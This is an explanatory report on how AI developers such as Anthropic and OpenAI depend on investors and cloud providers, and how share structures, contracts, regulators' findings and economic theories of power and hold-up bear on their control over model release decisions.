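# How dependence on outside investors and cloud providers affects AI developers' control over deployment

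## What developers decide about release, and what they must buy or borrow to do it

AI developers train large models and offer them to other people, usually for a fee. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, are the best-known developers that are not part of a larger technology company. Both raise much of their money from other companies and run their models on other companies' machines. In several cases, the same outside company owns shares in the developer, rents computing power to it, sells its models and builds competing ones. Developers have also committed to withholding or restricting models that prove dangerous. Their ability to keep these commitments depends partly on how free they are to turn down revenue that their investors and cloud providers expect.

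### The parts of a deployment decision

A deployment decision covers whether, when, to whom and under what rules to make a model available, and whether to withdraw it. Most current models go through a series of these decisions, although the word "release" suggests a single moment. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) describe a cycle in which the developer assesses the risk, adds safeguards and assesses again. If the risk is still too high, the developer adds more safeguards, halts the launch, or recalls a model already on the market.

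The most visible release decision is whether to launch a model or keep it back. Developers test a new model for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and compare the results with thresholds they wrote down beforehand. Ziosi and colleagues found that some companies rule out releasing a model that crosses a threshold, while others require stronger safeguards before release. The second approach probably leaves more room for commercial pressure, because there is nearly always some version of the product that the company could ship, and the argument becomes whether the safeguards are good enough. Developers also often leave out the safety margin called for in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which leaves more to judgement when money is at stake.

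Developers also decide who gets access to a model. Seven developers disclosed their release stages in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a survey of what AI companies make public. The stages include use inside the company, work with trusted outside testers, trials that show different versions to different users, availability in some products and countries, and general availability. A developer can stop at any of them. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released two variants of one underlying model, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2 only to vetted organisations, through verification programmes for cybersecurity and biomedical research, while Claude Fable 5.2 has no such restriction. A single model can therefore involve several deployment decisions, and an outside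 partner might care about only one of them.

Outsiders know least about how developers use their own systems internally. Ziosi and colleagues point out that the most advanced systems often go to a developer's own staff first, and some researchers suspect that companies have hardly any procedure for approving such use. Internal use also runs on rented machines, so a cloud provider may know more about it than the public does.

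The developer also decides what customers may use the model for, which requests the model refuses, and what the filters block. Keeping these rules can hurt the developer's business. In February 2026 the US government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in a dispute over its limits on military use, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*.

After launch, a developer's ability to monitor a model and, if necessary, withdraw it depends on how the model was released. With hosted access, the model stays on a server and customers send requests to it. With open weights, the developer publishes the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone can download and run them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists the controls that the operator of a hosted model keeps: monitoring its use, slowing it down, revoking a customer's access, patching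 the model and retiring it. The developer has none of these controls over copies that others have already downloaded. Even with hosted access, if the model runs on a cloud provider's own service, the provider may hold some of these controls and may judge the risk differently from the developer.

### Compute, and the companies that rent it out

Every part of a deployment decision depends on compute, meaning the chips, data centres and power that train and run AI models. Training is the long computation, over large amounts of text and other data, that produces the model. Inference is the computation behind each answer the finished model gives, so its cost to the developer grows with the number of users. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition regulator, explains that both use specialised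 chips. If chips are short, serving customers of the current model leaves fewer for training the next one. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, more than half of its revenue for the period.

Few developers own enough machines, so they rent computing capacity from cloud providers, the largest of which are Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. All three parent companies also design AI chips. In January 2025, FTC staff noted that customers could only rent those chips, and only through the designer's own cloud. That has since loosened a little, and Anthropic now expects to get Google-designed chips from Google "and other providers". Nvidia's widely used programming platform, CUDA, works only with Nvidia's chips, so a developer that switches to another company's chips may have to rewrite a good deal of code.

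Firms such as CoreWeave, Lambda, Nscale and TensorWave specialise in renting out AI hardware, which gives developers an alternative to the three big clouds. Dina (2026), in *TensorWave will supply OpenAI with 457MW of AMD-powered AI capacity*, reported a six-year agreement of this kind (megawatts measure the electrical power a data centre draws). The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic agreed to spend up to $86 billion on Nvidia chips from Nscale and Lambda. Lenders also help finance hardware for developers. In some recent deals, a special-purpose company borrows money to buy chips and rents them to Anthropic, while the chipmaker Broadcom backs the debt.

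Data centres take a long time to build, so developers have to order capacity before they know how well their models will sell. They often commit to paying for it whether or not they use it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in early 2026 that a company could go bankrupt if it bought compute on a forecast that misjudged the growth of demand by a single year. Finance affects release decisions partly because revenue forecasts depend on models going on sale roughly when planned and to roughly the planned customers. A developer that delays a model for safety reasons departs from the forecast it used to order capacity.

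### One company in four roles

A cloud provider can be an AI developer's investor, supplier, sales channel and rival at once, as Amazon is for Anthropic. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic so far. Anthropic trains and runs Claude in Amazon's data centres and on Amazon's chips. Through a service called Bedrock, businesses buy access to Claude with their existing Amazon accounts, and Amazon bills them, keeps a fee and passes on the rest. Such cloud platform sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Amazon also offers its own AI models, which compete with Claude.

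In the prospectus for its initial public offering, Anthropic calls the cloud providers "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*). It warns that these overlapping roles could create conflicts of interest and "adversely affect our access to compute" (quoted in Reuters, *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners*, 2026). The providers can also see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms, which Anthropic says could influence how much capacity they give it and how actively they promote its products.

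Lawyers draft the risk section of a prospectus to protect the company from later lawsuits, and they include dangers that may never arise. Anthropic's warning is therefore good evidence that the means of pressure exist, but poor evidence that anyone has used them. In the same document, Anthropic presents the partnerships as an advantage that lets it reach customers faster than it could alone, but a company selling its shares has reasons to say that too.

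The FTC study is more independent, since staff could compel the companies to hand over documents. It covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's separate partnerships with Anthropic. The developers had to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's own cloud services, which the staff call "circular spending". Some agreements also gave the cloud provider rights to consultation, control or exclusivity, and in some cases possible influence through board seats. However, staff anonymised or combined many of the details, and several of the agreements have changed since the companies' submissions ended in September 2024.

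### Who depends on whom

By late 2026 the three big cloud companies had ties to both of the leading independent developers.

| Cloud company | Roles towards Anthropic | Roles towards OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Investor and lender, compute supplier, sales channel, rival | Investor, compute supplier, sales channel, rival |
| Google | Investor, compute supplier, sales channel, rival | Cloud partner, rival |
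| Microsoft | Compute supplier, sales channel, rival, planned buyer of shares in a private sale alongside the IPO | Shareholder, compute supplier, sales channel, licensee of the models, rival |

Anthropic appears to depend on outsiders more for computing capacity than for cash. It had raised about $141 billion by the end of June 2026 and still held most of it. By November, its commitments to buy or lease, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, had reached $900.9 billion, Observer reported. Anthropic has spread these across Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Broadcom and SpaceXAI, a competing developer. No single supplier could easily stop it from operating altogether, but Anthropic says moving its workloads elsewhere would be costly and slow.

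OpenAI began with one partner, Microsoft, which first invested in 2019 and still holds 27% of the company, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology*. Close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs for 2025 went to Microsoft, according to the newsletter capefearadvisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which relies on leaked accounts. OpenAI already had deals with Amazon's and Google's clouds before it and Microsoft rewrote their agreement in April 2026, as Foley (2026) notes in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*. Amazon agreed in February to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, according to index.vn's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise partnership to end exclusivity*.

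The suppliers also depend on OpenAI in turn. OpenAI has promised its cloud and chip partners more than $730 billion, about three quarters of it to Oracle and Microsoft, though many of these sums are upper limits rather than guaranteed purchases. On 4 December 2026, amid news that OpenAI's revenue was running almost 20% below its internal plan, Oracle's shares fell 9.4% and those of the chip designer Cerebras 17.7%. *730 Milliarden versprochen, 50 Milliarden Umsatz* (2026), an analysis on a German investor site, puts OpenAI's possible share of Oracle's order book at around 45%. A supplier with such a strong interest in OpenAI's sales has good reason not to cut it off, so a threat to do so may not be very believable.

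Google is a useful comparison with Anthropic and OpenAI because no outside cloud provider has to agree to the launch of its Gemini models. It bought the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014, designs its own AI chips, runs its own cloud and funds Gemini from the wider business of its parent, Alphabet. It still faces pressure from Alphabet's shareholders and from competition for the same customers. If Google rushes or holds back releases much as Anthropic and OpenAI do, dependence on outside clouds is less likely to explain those two companies' decisions.

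### Formal and effective control

Formal control is the legal right to make a decision under a company's charter, a class of shares or a contract. Effective control is the ability to determine the decision in practice, whoever holds the legal right. Suppose a developer's board delays a finished model for three more months of safety tests. The board has formal control because no shareholder can veto the delay and no contract fixes a launch date. But the developer has already rented the chips to serve the model and must pay for them whether or not it has customers. The board keeps effective control if it waits the three months anyway, but loses it if it gives up after two weeks because the company can't afford to wait, even though nobody has invoked a clause against it.

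On paper, Anthropic looks well protected from investor control. Its November filing provides for the founders to hold 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters and for a trust to elect most of the board, while Amazon and Google receive shares without votes. OpenAI's position is more mixed. Under the April 2026 terms that Microsoft (2026) published, OpenAI may now sell on any cloud, but its products go to Azure first unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support them. Microsoft therefore has a formal right over where a product appears first, but not over whether it is released.

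Mondaq's legal commentary *What the OpenAI/Microsoft and Anthropic/Amazon Deals Reveal* describes OpenAI and Anthropic as reaching a similar position, OpenAI mainly through contracts and Anthropic through engineering. Its sharpest point is that the parties can renegotiate a contract, but doing so would not undo years of tuning a model to one company's chips. This is a reasonable argument about bargaining power, but it is not evidence about releases, since the commentary examines no case in which a partner's wishes changed one.

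It can be difficult to tell whether dependence on investors and cloud providers changes what developers decide about release or only makes it more expensive to decide freely, because a high enough expense works like a veto. Developers also want revenue for their own reasons, so a hurried launch doesn't prove that a partner pressed for it. An investor or cloud provider that fears lawsuits or embarrassment could also press for more caution than the developer wants. The best evidence would come from cases where a developer and a partner wanted different things and the public can see which of them got its way.

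## How needing someone's money or machines can give them a say

When a developer and a partner want different things, the outcome depends partly on how much the developer needs what the partner supplies. Sociologists and economists have studied this kind of dependence for decades, mostly with lenders, car makers and small start-ups in mind. Some assumptions in these older theories fit today's AI companies poorly.

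### Need and alternatives

Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, uses the example of a home builder who needs a loan. The builder depends on the loan agency more if he badly wants the house, and less if he can easily borrow elsewhere. The cost of borrowing elsewhere also affects his dependence. Emerson sets the agency's power over the builder equal to the builder's dependence on the agency, P(ab) = D(ba), where a is the agency and b the builder.

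The sociologist Richard Emerson measured power by how much resistance it could overcome, and he didn't limit it to matters involving the thing supplied. Someone who needs another person's affection, for instance, may go along with that person's crimes. In the same way, a cloud provider could use a developer's need for chips to pressure it over a release date, even though the date has nothing to do with chips.

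Pfeffer and Salancik (1978), in *The External Control of Organizations*, applied this idea to organisations, in what scholars call resource dependence theory. In this theory, organisations respond to outsiders who control what they need to survive, and their managers try to reduce that dependence. According to Jaquette's lecture notes, *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson's Theory of Power*, Pfeffer and Salancik went beyond Emerson's focus on need and alternatives by asking how much say the supplier has over who gets the resource. Every organisation needs electricity, but a power company can't simply refuse to sell it to one of them. They also distinguished the size of a supply from how critical it is. A supplier of 40% of a developer's compute may matter less if half of those machines run research that can wait.

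*Resource Dependence Theory* (Davis and Cobb, 2009) ranks the ways managers can reduce dependence by how much freedom the company gives up. The least binding is to keep several suppliers, as Anthropic does for compute. Alliances and joint ventures are more binding. Offering the supplier a board seat is riskier still, because the company trades some independence for support. The most binding is to merge with the supplier, which is hardly feasible for a developer when the supplier is as large as Amazon.

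The evidence for resource dependence theory is weaker than its fame suggests. Much of the original data compared whole industries, and patterns across industries may not hold for individual companies. For example, Pfeffer and Salancik linked industry concentration to competitors sharing directors, although US law had banned such sharing since 1914. Davis and Cobb think the result probably came from industry categories so broad that they grouped drug companies with paint makers. *More than a Metaphor* (Wry et al., 2013) cites Pfeffer's 2003 introduction to his and Salancik's book for the worry that the theory had become little more than an appealing metaphor. The theory is useful for identifying what to look for in a developer's supply arrangements, but it is a poor guide to who will win a particular dispute.

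### Decisions the contract left open

A contract can limit what a partner may do only in situations its drafters thought of. Economists call a contract incomplete when it doesn't settle every future case, and in practice long contracts never do. An investor and a developer who signed a deal in 2023 could hardly have listed the dangerous abilities a model might have three years later, so it matters a great deal who decides when something unforeseen happens.

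Aghion and Bolton (1992), in *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting*, asked who should have the right to decide when an investor cares only about money and a founder also cares about something else. Hart (2001), in *Financial Contracting*, gives an example. A founder owns 10% of a project's returns and would get satisfaction worth $100 from keeping it going. Closing it would save $200. The founder's share of that saving is only $20, so the founder keeps the project open, although the founder and investor together would be $100 better off if it closed. An investor with the right to decide would close it. But the investor would also close it if the saving were only $80, which is less than the founder's satisfaction from keeping it open.

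Neither the founder nor the financier should therefore always decide. Aghion and Bolton propose letting control depend on how things turn out, and ordinary debt does roughly this. The owners decide as long as the company pays what it owes, and the lenders gain powers when it doesn't. Research on venture capital contracts also found that control tends to pass to the financier after poor results. Hart points out that the theory doesn't require this pattern, since a founder could also be the wrong person to run a company that has succeeded. Vauhkonen (2002), in *An incomplete contracts approach to financial contracting*, showed that Aghion and Bolton's main result needs an extra condition.

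Hart also points out that an investor can pay a founder to give way much more easily than a founder can pay an investor. Suppose the investor has control and closing the project would save $80. The founder would pay up to $92 to keep it open, and the investor would accept anything above $72, but a founder with that much money might not have needed an investor.

A developer's wish to test a model for longer is like the founder's satisfaction in this example, because the developer values it and the investor may not. But Hart counts an outcome as efficient when it is best for the founder and the investor taken together. This standard leaves out people whom a dangerous model might harm, so an efficient arrangement could still lead to a model being released too early.

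A right to decide can also give its holder less control than it appears to. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority. In their model, a subordinate proposes projects to a superior who can always say no. With probability E, the superior learns enough to judge for herself and picks the project she likes best. Otherwise she approves the proposal, because a blind choice of her own might be worse. The subordinate has an informed proposal with probability e, so his choice prevails with probability (1 − E) × e. Suppose, for illustration, that an investor can veto every launch but studies only one in five closely, and that the developer's staff have an informed proposal nine times in ten. The staff's choice then prevails in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of cases.

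Aghion and Tirole found that a superior with the right to decide has less real authority when she is overloaded, when the decision is urgent or when she shares that right with others. A group of investors with votes in a fast-moving AI company probably has all three problems. They also found that subordinates may tell a superior less if she can overrule them and wants very different things. A veto could therefore leave an investor knowing less about a model's risks.

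In this theory, the subordinate's real authority comes entirely from knowing more. But an AI developer can know more about its model than anyone else and still be unable to run it without another company's chips.

### Hold-up

Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, showed how one side of a fair bargain can force worse terms on the other once the other has invested in it. In their example, a publisher agrees to pay $5,500 a day to use a printing press. The owner spends $4,000 a day on buying the press and $1,500 on running it, so the owner just breaks even. Once the press is in place, the next-best customer would pay only $3,500. The publisher can now push the price down towards $3,500, and the owner will still do better to accept. The owner can also pressure the publisher by threatening to remove the press.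 Klein and colleagues note that this threat is believable even if it would break the contract, because a newspaper without a press suffers serious losses even in the very short run.

This kind of pressure is called hold-up, and AI developers and their suppliers are both vulnerable to it. Developers spend years fitting their software to one company's chips, and suppliers build data centres that they may struggle to rent to anyone else.

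Economists still disagree about the most famous real example. In 1919 General Motors agreed to buy nearly all its closed car bodies from Fisher Body for ten years, at cost plus 17.6%. The promise protected Fisher, which had to expand its plants to serve one customer. Demand for closed cars then rose sharply. In Klein and colleagues' account, Fisher's prices became too high and it refused to build plants next to General Motors' assembly plants, until General Motors bought the rest of the company in 1926.

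Coase (2000), in *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors*, finds that the plants Fisher built between 1922 and 1925 were close to General Motors' own, and concludes that there was no evidence of a hold-up. Casadesus-Masanell and Spulber (2000), in *The Fable of Fisher Body*, see trust rather than opportunism in the relationship. Freeland (2000), in *Creating Holdup through Vertical Integration*, attributes the 1926 purchase mainly to fears that the Fisher brothers would leave and to problems in paying for new plants. He thinks the brothers did hold up General Motors, but only after the merger had made them its employees.

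Klein (2009), in *Asset specificity and holdups*, accepted that the plants were in the right places. He now dated the hold-up to 1922, when General Motors agreed to pay half the cost of new plants without changing the price formula, which raised Fisher's profits. Coase had considered such payments normal business, because customers often pay for equipment that serves only them.

The printing press example works whether or not this hold-up happened. But scholars with access to the companies' letters and sworn testimony can't agree on whether it did, so outsiders should be slow to conclude that pressure led to a renegotiated cloud contract. Klein himself thinks that contracts and reputations prevent most hold-ups. He expects one when something happens that the contract didn't cover and a company would gain more from the hold-up than it would lose through damage to its reputation, even if neither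 side has deceived the other.

The Fisher Body case also shows how little control a large shareholding can give. General Motors owned 60% of Fisher from 1919, but a trust held the shares for the first five years. Fisher's side named half of the trustees, who had to act unanimously, and chose five of the seven members of the committee that ran operations.

### A test for threats

These theories suggest a simple test of whether a threat will change a deployment decision. It uses four quantities:

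- L is what the developer would lose if it refused and the partner carried out the threat.
- V is the most the developer would give up to keep its own decision.
- C is what carrying out the threat would cost the partner.
- G is what the partner would gain from getting its way.

The threat works if L is greater than V and G is greater than C. By the time a partner carries out a threat, the developer has already refused, so the partner gains only if the developer gives in later or other companies take its next threat more seriously.

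The numbers in this example are invented. A developer buys 40% of its compute from one supplier, which also sells the developer's models to its own customers. The developer wants three more months of safety tests before it launches a new model. The supplier wants the launch now and threatens to withdraw its machines. Without them, the developer would lose $300 million a month in sales of its existing models but save $100 million in rent, for a net loss of $200 million a month. Replacing the machines would take six months, so L is $1,200 million. The developer would give up at most $700 million to keep its three months of tests. The supplier has other customers waiting and could rent out the machines again after a month, so carrying out the threat would cost it only $80 million in lost rent, after savings on electricity. An early launch is worth $250 million to it. Both conditions hold, since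 $1,200 million is more than $700 million and $80 million is less than $250 million, so the developer gives in.

Now suppose the developer has already adapted its software to a second supplier's chips and reserved space there, so it could move within a month at a cost of $150 million. L falls to $350 million, and the developer can refuse. But if the reservation costs $25 million a month, the developer pays $300 million a year even if nobody threatens it. It would also still give in if it valued a delay at only $100 million, so a partner is likely to get its way first on matters the developer cares less about. The second supplier would be no help if it also wanted an early launch and refused to take on the extra work.

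The third case also has only one supplier, but it built its data centre for this developer and would need nine months to find other customers. Carrying out the threat would cost the supplier $720 million, for a gain of $250 million. The developer would still lose more from being cut off than it would gain from the delay, but it has little reason to believe the threat.

| Invented case, $ million | L | V | C | G | Result |
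|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier with other customers waiting | 1,200 | 700 | 80 | 250 | Early launch |
| Second supplier ready | 350 | 700 | 80 | 250 | Full tests |
| One supplier that needs the revenue | 1,200 | 700 | 720 | 250 | Full tests |

The third case is closer than the table suggests, because the supplier could cut the developer off and see who gives in first. The developer would lose $200 million a month and reach its limit after three and a half months, while the supplier would lose $80 million a month and reach its limit after slightly more than three.

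In the first case, the developer would do better to pay the supplier to accept the delay. Any sum between $250 million and $700 million would leave both better off than an early launch. An outsider would then see a fully tested model and a larger compute bill, and might wrongly conclude that the supplier had no influence. Hart's founder couldn't afford such a payment, but Anthropic, with its large cash reserves, might be able to.

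### The power of large customers

However, large customers also have power over their suppliers, so a developer that spends tens of billions of dollars on compute may be able to set its own terms. Emerson treated dependence as mutual. Davis and Cobb give the example of General Motors, which couldn't easily get enough car bodies elsewhere, and Fisher Body, which relied on General Motors as its main buyer. Oracle may be in Fisher's position because it relies heavily on OpenAI's orders.

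The objection is a good answer to threats to cut off supply, but other kinds of pressure remain. Emerson argued that equal dependence doesn't cancel power, because each side can still have a strong hold over the other. If OpenAI needs Oracle's machines and Oracle needs OpenAI's payments, both need OpenAI's sales to grow, and a delayed model hurts them both. A customer also has less power once it signs a contract. General Motors gave up the threat to buy elsewhere when it promised its business to Fisher, and a developer weakens the same threat when it promises to pay for machines whether or not it uses them.

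### Influence without a threat

In what is usually called anticipated reaction, a developer may do what it expects its main supplier to want before the supplier has said anything or even formed an opinion. To apply the test when it isn't sure the supplier would retaliate, the developer multiplies its loss L by the probability p of retaliation, and gives in if p × L is greater than V. With a single supplier and the figures above, the developer would give up its three months of tests only if it thought retaliation more than 58% likely. For a decision worth $100 million to it, a probability of about 8% would be enough.

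Emerson's definition explains why this is hard to observe. Power becomes visible only when the stronger side demands something that the weaker side doesn't want to do. French and Raven (1959), in *The Bases of Social Power*, similarly defined the strength of someone's power as the most influence they could exert, and noted that people often use less. If a developer never proposes a delay that its supplier would dislike, the supplier never has to object, and outsiders will find no evidence of its power.

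People who often have to give way may also change what they value, so that giving way hurts less. Emerson called this cost reduction. At an AI developer, staff who once wanted three months of tests might come to think three weeks is plenty. They could then truthfully say that nobody had pressed them, even though the supplier had influenced the decision.

Internal messages that gave a partner's likely reaction as the reason for a decision would be strong evidence of such influence, but companies rarely publish them. Researchers can also compare a developer's decisions before and after its dependence on a partner changed. OpenAI and Microsoft loosened their agreement in April 2026, which allows a rough comparison, since OpenAI's models, competitors and finances have also changed since then.

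## Shares, board seats and conditions attached to investment

Shareholders don't vote on whether to launch a model. Under Delaware law, which governs both Anthropic and OpenAI, the directors run the company, and they usually leave launches to the chief executive. An investor who wants to speed up or delay a launch has to act through the directors or through something else the company needs from the investor.

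### How investors gain a say

Voting shares give investors indirect power over what a company launches. Whoever holds most of the votes elects the directors, the directors hire and dismiss the chief executive, and the chief executive decides what to launch. An investor with 20% of the votes needs the support of other shareholders to elect the directors. Companies can also issue shares with many votes or with none, so an investor may own a large part of a company's value and have no power over its board.

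Large investors often negotiate a board seat as well. A director hears about new models early and votes on board decisions, but owes a legal duty to the company, not to the investor who chose them. An observer attends meetings and reads board papers but cannot vote. Microsoft held an observer's seat at OpenAI until July 2024. FTC staff noted that one person had earlier sat on both companies' boards for more than three years.

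A veto right lets an investor block decisions listed in the contract, typically issuing new shares, selling the company or borrowing heavily. The list rarely includes product launches, but a developer that needs an investor's consent to raise money may have to offer something in return, which could include concessions on products. Consultation rights are weaker, because the company must inform or hear the investor but can ignore the advice. They still give the investor information, which matters a good deal if, as Aghion and Tirole argued, the better-informed side often gets its way.

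Investors can also promise a large sum and pay it in parts, some of them only when the company meets a condition. Even without conditions, the company may have received much less than the announced total. By the end of March 2026, Microsoft had paid OpenAI $11.8 billion of the $13 billion it had committed, according to om.co's *What Microsoft’s 10-Q Says About OpenAI* (2026).

Venture capital firms, which buy stakes in young companies, combine all these rights. *Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World* (Kaplan and Strömberg, 2003) examines the contracts for 213 investments by 14 venture capital firms in 119 American companies. The contracts set out separate terms for profits, votes, board seats and who gets paid first if the company closes. Investors held a majority of the board in about a quarter of the cases and founders in about one in seven. In the rest, neither side had a majority,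 and outside directors held the deciding votes.

Many of these rights changed with the company's results. If profits fell below a set figure, for example, the investors might gain a majority of the votes. Some changes depended on non-financial events, such as regulators approving a new drug. Investors generally took full control of companies that did badly. Founders kept more control as results improved, and when a company did very well, the investors kept their share of the profits but gave up most of their other rights. Nearly all the contracts converted the investors' special shares into ordinary ones if the company went public on good enough terms.

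Anthropic fits this pattern because its founders kept control through very fast growth. But the comparison is limited, since a venture capital firm that gives up its votes has little other influence over the company, while Amazon would still supply Anthropic's computing power. The findings do suggest that a developer is most likely to lose control to its investors when sales disappoint. Holding back a model lowers sales, so a cautious developer could weaken its position in the next negotiations.

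### What FTC staff found in three partnerships

The FTC staff study of January 2025 is a rare source on the contracts between AI developers and cloud companies, which few outsiders have read. In January 2024 the agency sent orders to the five companies involved under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it collect confidential information without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Staff compared the companies' internal documents with press reports and public statements. They stressed that the study was neither a legal analysis nor a full economic one.

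At least one partnership let the cloud company's senior executives consult with or advise the developer, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. Staff thought these rights might let a cloud company influence a developer, but added that companies had used them to differing degrees and that some mattered more than others to daily operations.

One cloud company sought parity (equal treatment) between its customers and the developer's own in areas including features, pricing and marketing. Its "core ask" was that its customers get models and updates at the same time as the developer's. In at least one case, the developer effectively could not release a new model on its own service before launching it on the partner's cloud. It also could not keep a substantially better model for its own customers.

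A parity rule like this restricts how a developer can release a model, though it doesn't force the developer to release anything. A developer might want to spend a month offering a risky model only on its own service, where it can watch how people use it, and then move to other platforms if nothing goes wrong. Under strict parity, it would have to give up the trial month or delay the launch everywhere.

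Staff also found that several cloud companies treated their investments as linked to the developer's promise to buy cloud services, although one had publicly described the two as separate deals. One company reasoned that it could resell the machines or use them itself if its partner ran out of money, which would make a threat to cut a developer off more credible.

One partnership gave the cloud company input on a subject that staff redacted, so readers can't tell whether it was product launches or something minor. Staff also seldom named the company when describing a particular right, so these terms can't be assumed to come from a single contract.

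*Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (Holyoak, 2025), joined by fellow FTC commissioner Andrew Ferguson, welcomed the staff study's detail on the contracts but dissented from its chapter on possible effects, which covers access to chips and engineers, the cost of switching suppliers and the sharing of sensitive information. Holyoak also shared concerns that Ferguson set out separately, and suggested investigating whether contracts between cloud companies and developers include terms that restrict speech in consumer products. Cloud companies could use such terms to influence what a model may say as well as when it is released, but the staff study doesn't settle whether any of them do.

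### How the UK regulator judged influence

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which reviews mergers, examined the same three partnerships. UK law has three levels of control. The lowest, "material influence", is the ability to affect another company's commercial policy, meaning how it behaves in the market. The next, "de facto control", is the ability to decide that policy in practice. The highest is a controlling interest, normally more than half of the votes. Reaching any level, or moving up from one to the next, can count as a merger. The CMA usually presumes material influence when a shareholder has more than 25% of the votes, but it also looks at board seats and commercial dependence.

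On 5 March 2025, the CMA decided not to review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger (*Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc*, 2025). It found that Microsoft had a "high degree" of material influence over OpenAI but didn't control its commercial policy, according to MLex's *Microsoft-OpenAI relationship detailed in text of UK watchdog's merger analysis* (2025). According to City AM's *CMA clears probe into Microsoft’s OpenAI investment*, the CMA dated this influence to Microsoft's first investment in 2019, which was far too long ago to review. A later rise to de facto control would have counted as a new merger, but the CMA found none. Joel Bamford, an executive director of the CMA, said this conclusion took "recent changes" into account, according to ITPro's *The CMA just dropped its probe into the Microsoft–OpenAI deal*. He also warned against reading the decision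 as a clean bill of health.

The law firm Macfarlanes notes that important terms of the partnership changed during the CMA's 15-month inquiry. In January 2025, for instance, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI with new computing capacity. The relationship was therefore looser when the CMA reached its decision than when it opened the inquiry.

Google's partnership with Anthropic gave Google weaker rights. The CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision* lists non-voting shares, loans that could turn into more non-voting shares, and non-exclusive deals to supply computing power and sell the models. Google also had the right to be consulted on significant business issues, and to advise and address Anthropic on them. Some of the terms were in a side letter, a separate agreement that Google and Anthropic first signed in October 2022. The CMA learned about the rights in it only in April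 2024, while investigating Amazon, which suggests that journalists and researchers almost certainly miss other such documents.

In November 2024 the CMA decided that Google couldn't materially influence Anthropic's commercial policy and that Anthropic's UK sales were below the £70 million threshold, as Silicon Republic reported. Officials had looked at whether Google's investment gave it power over Anthropic's board and whether Anthropic relied too heavily on Google's infrastructure, according to Data Phoenix.

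Amazon's case, which closed that September, was less conclusive. Amazon had invested $4 billion that it could convert into non-voting shares, and it argued that this gave it no material influence, according to Competition Intelligence's *CMA decides that Amazon/ Anthropic does not qualify for investigation* (2024). The CMA closed the case because Anthropic's UK business was too small for the deal to qualify for investigation, so it did not have to decide whether Amazon was right. Amazon has since invested more than four times as much.

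The Microsoft decision comes closest to an official judgement of effective control over a leading AI developer, but it covers commercial policy as a whole, so it can't show that Microsoft changed any particular release. Competition law also gives partners a reason to avoid formal rights. FTC staff noted that when Microsoft gave up its observer seat during the regulators' inquiries, a spokesperson said the company would still receive information from OpenAI. The lack of a seat is therefore weak evidence that a partner has no influence.

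### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Financial Express describes the five classes of shares Anthropic had when it listed in November 2026.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders | One per share, 49.9% in total | Yes |
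| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most directors | No |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, with some legal exceptions | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Anthropic's founders could outvote someone who owned every Class A share. The Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses four of the seven directors. The founders and the Class A shareholders elect the other three, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, so in practice the founders choose them, and Amazon and Google choose no directors.

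The trust's majority may not be secure. thezvi concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. The founders' special share starts to lose its power once two or fewer founders or successors remain. These rules determine which insiders have control, and none gives a cloud provider a vote.

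Amazon owns about 14.7% of Anthropic and Google about 13.7%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Amazon also holds loans it could convert into shares. Full conversion would have raised its stake to 23.8%, but Amazon chose not to waive a cap on its ownership. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* reported that Google led the $26 billion private sale of shares alongside the listing, and that the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD also took part. Anthropic thus raised more money from its suppliers without giving them control of its board.

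Even with a rule about votes, a supplier can still use its contracts as leverage, and the founders can still worry about the share price when they plan a launch, especially if they expect to raise more money. Amazon and Google could also sell their shares. Class N shares generally convert to Class A shares when an unrelated buyer acquires them, but the new votes would still fall within the 49.9%, so a large sale would hurt the share price without threatening the founders' control.

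Amazon's stake also makes some of its threats less believable. Each $1 change in Anthropic's share price changes the value of that stake by about $1.9 billion. If Amazon withdrew its machines and the price fell by $5, Amazon would lose about $9.5 billion on paper, plus any lost rent. Like Oracle with OpenAI, Amazon might push for an early launch but be reluctant to punish a refusal.

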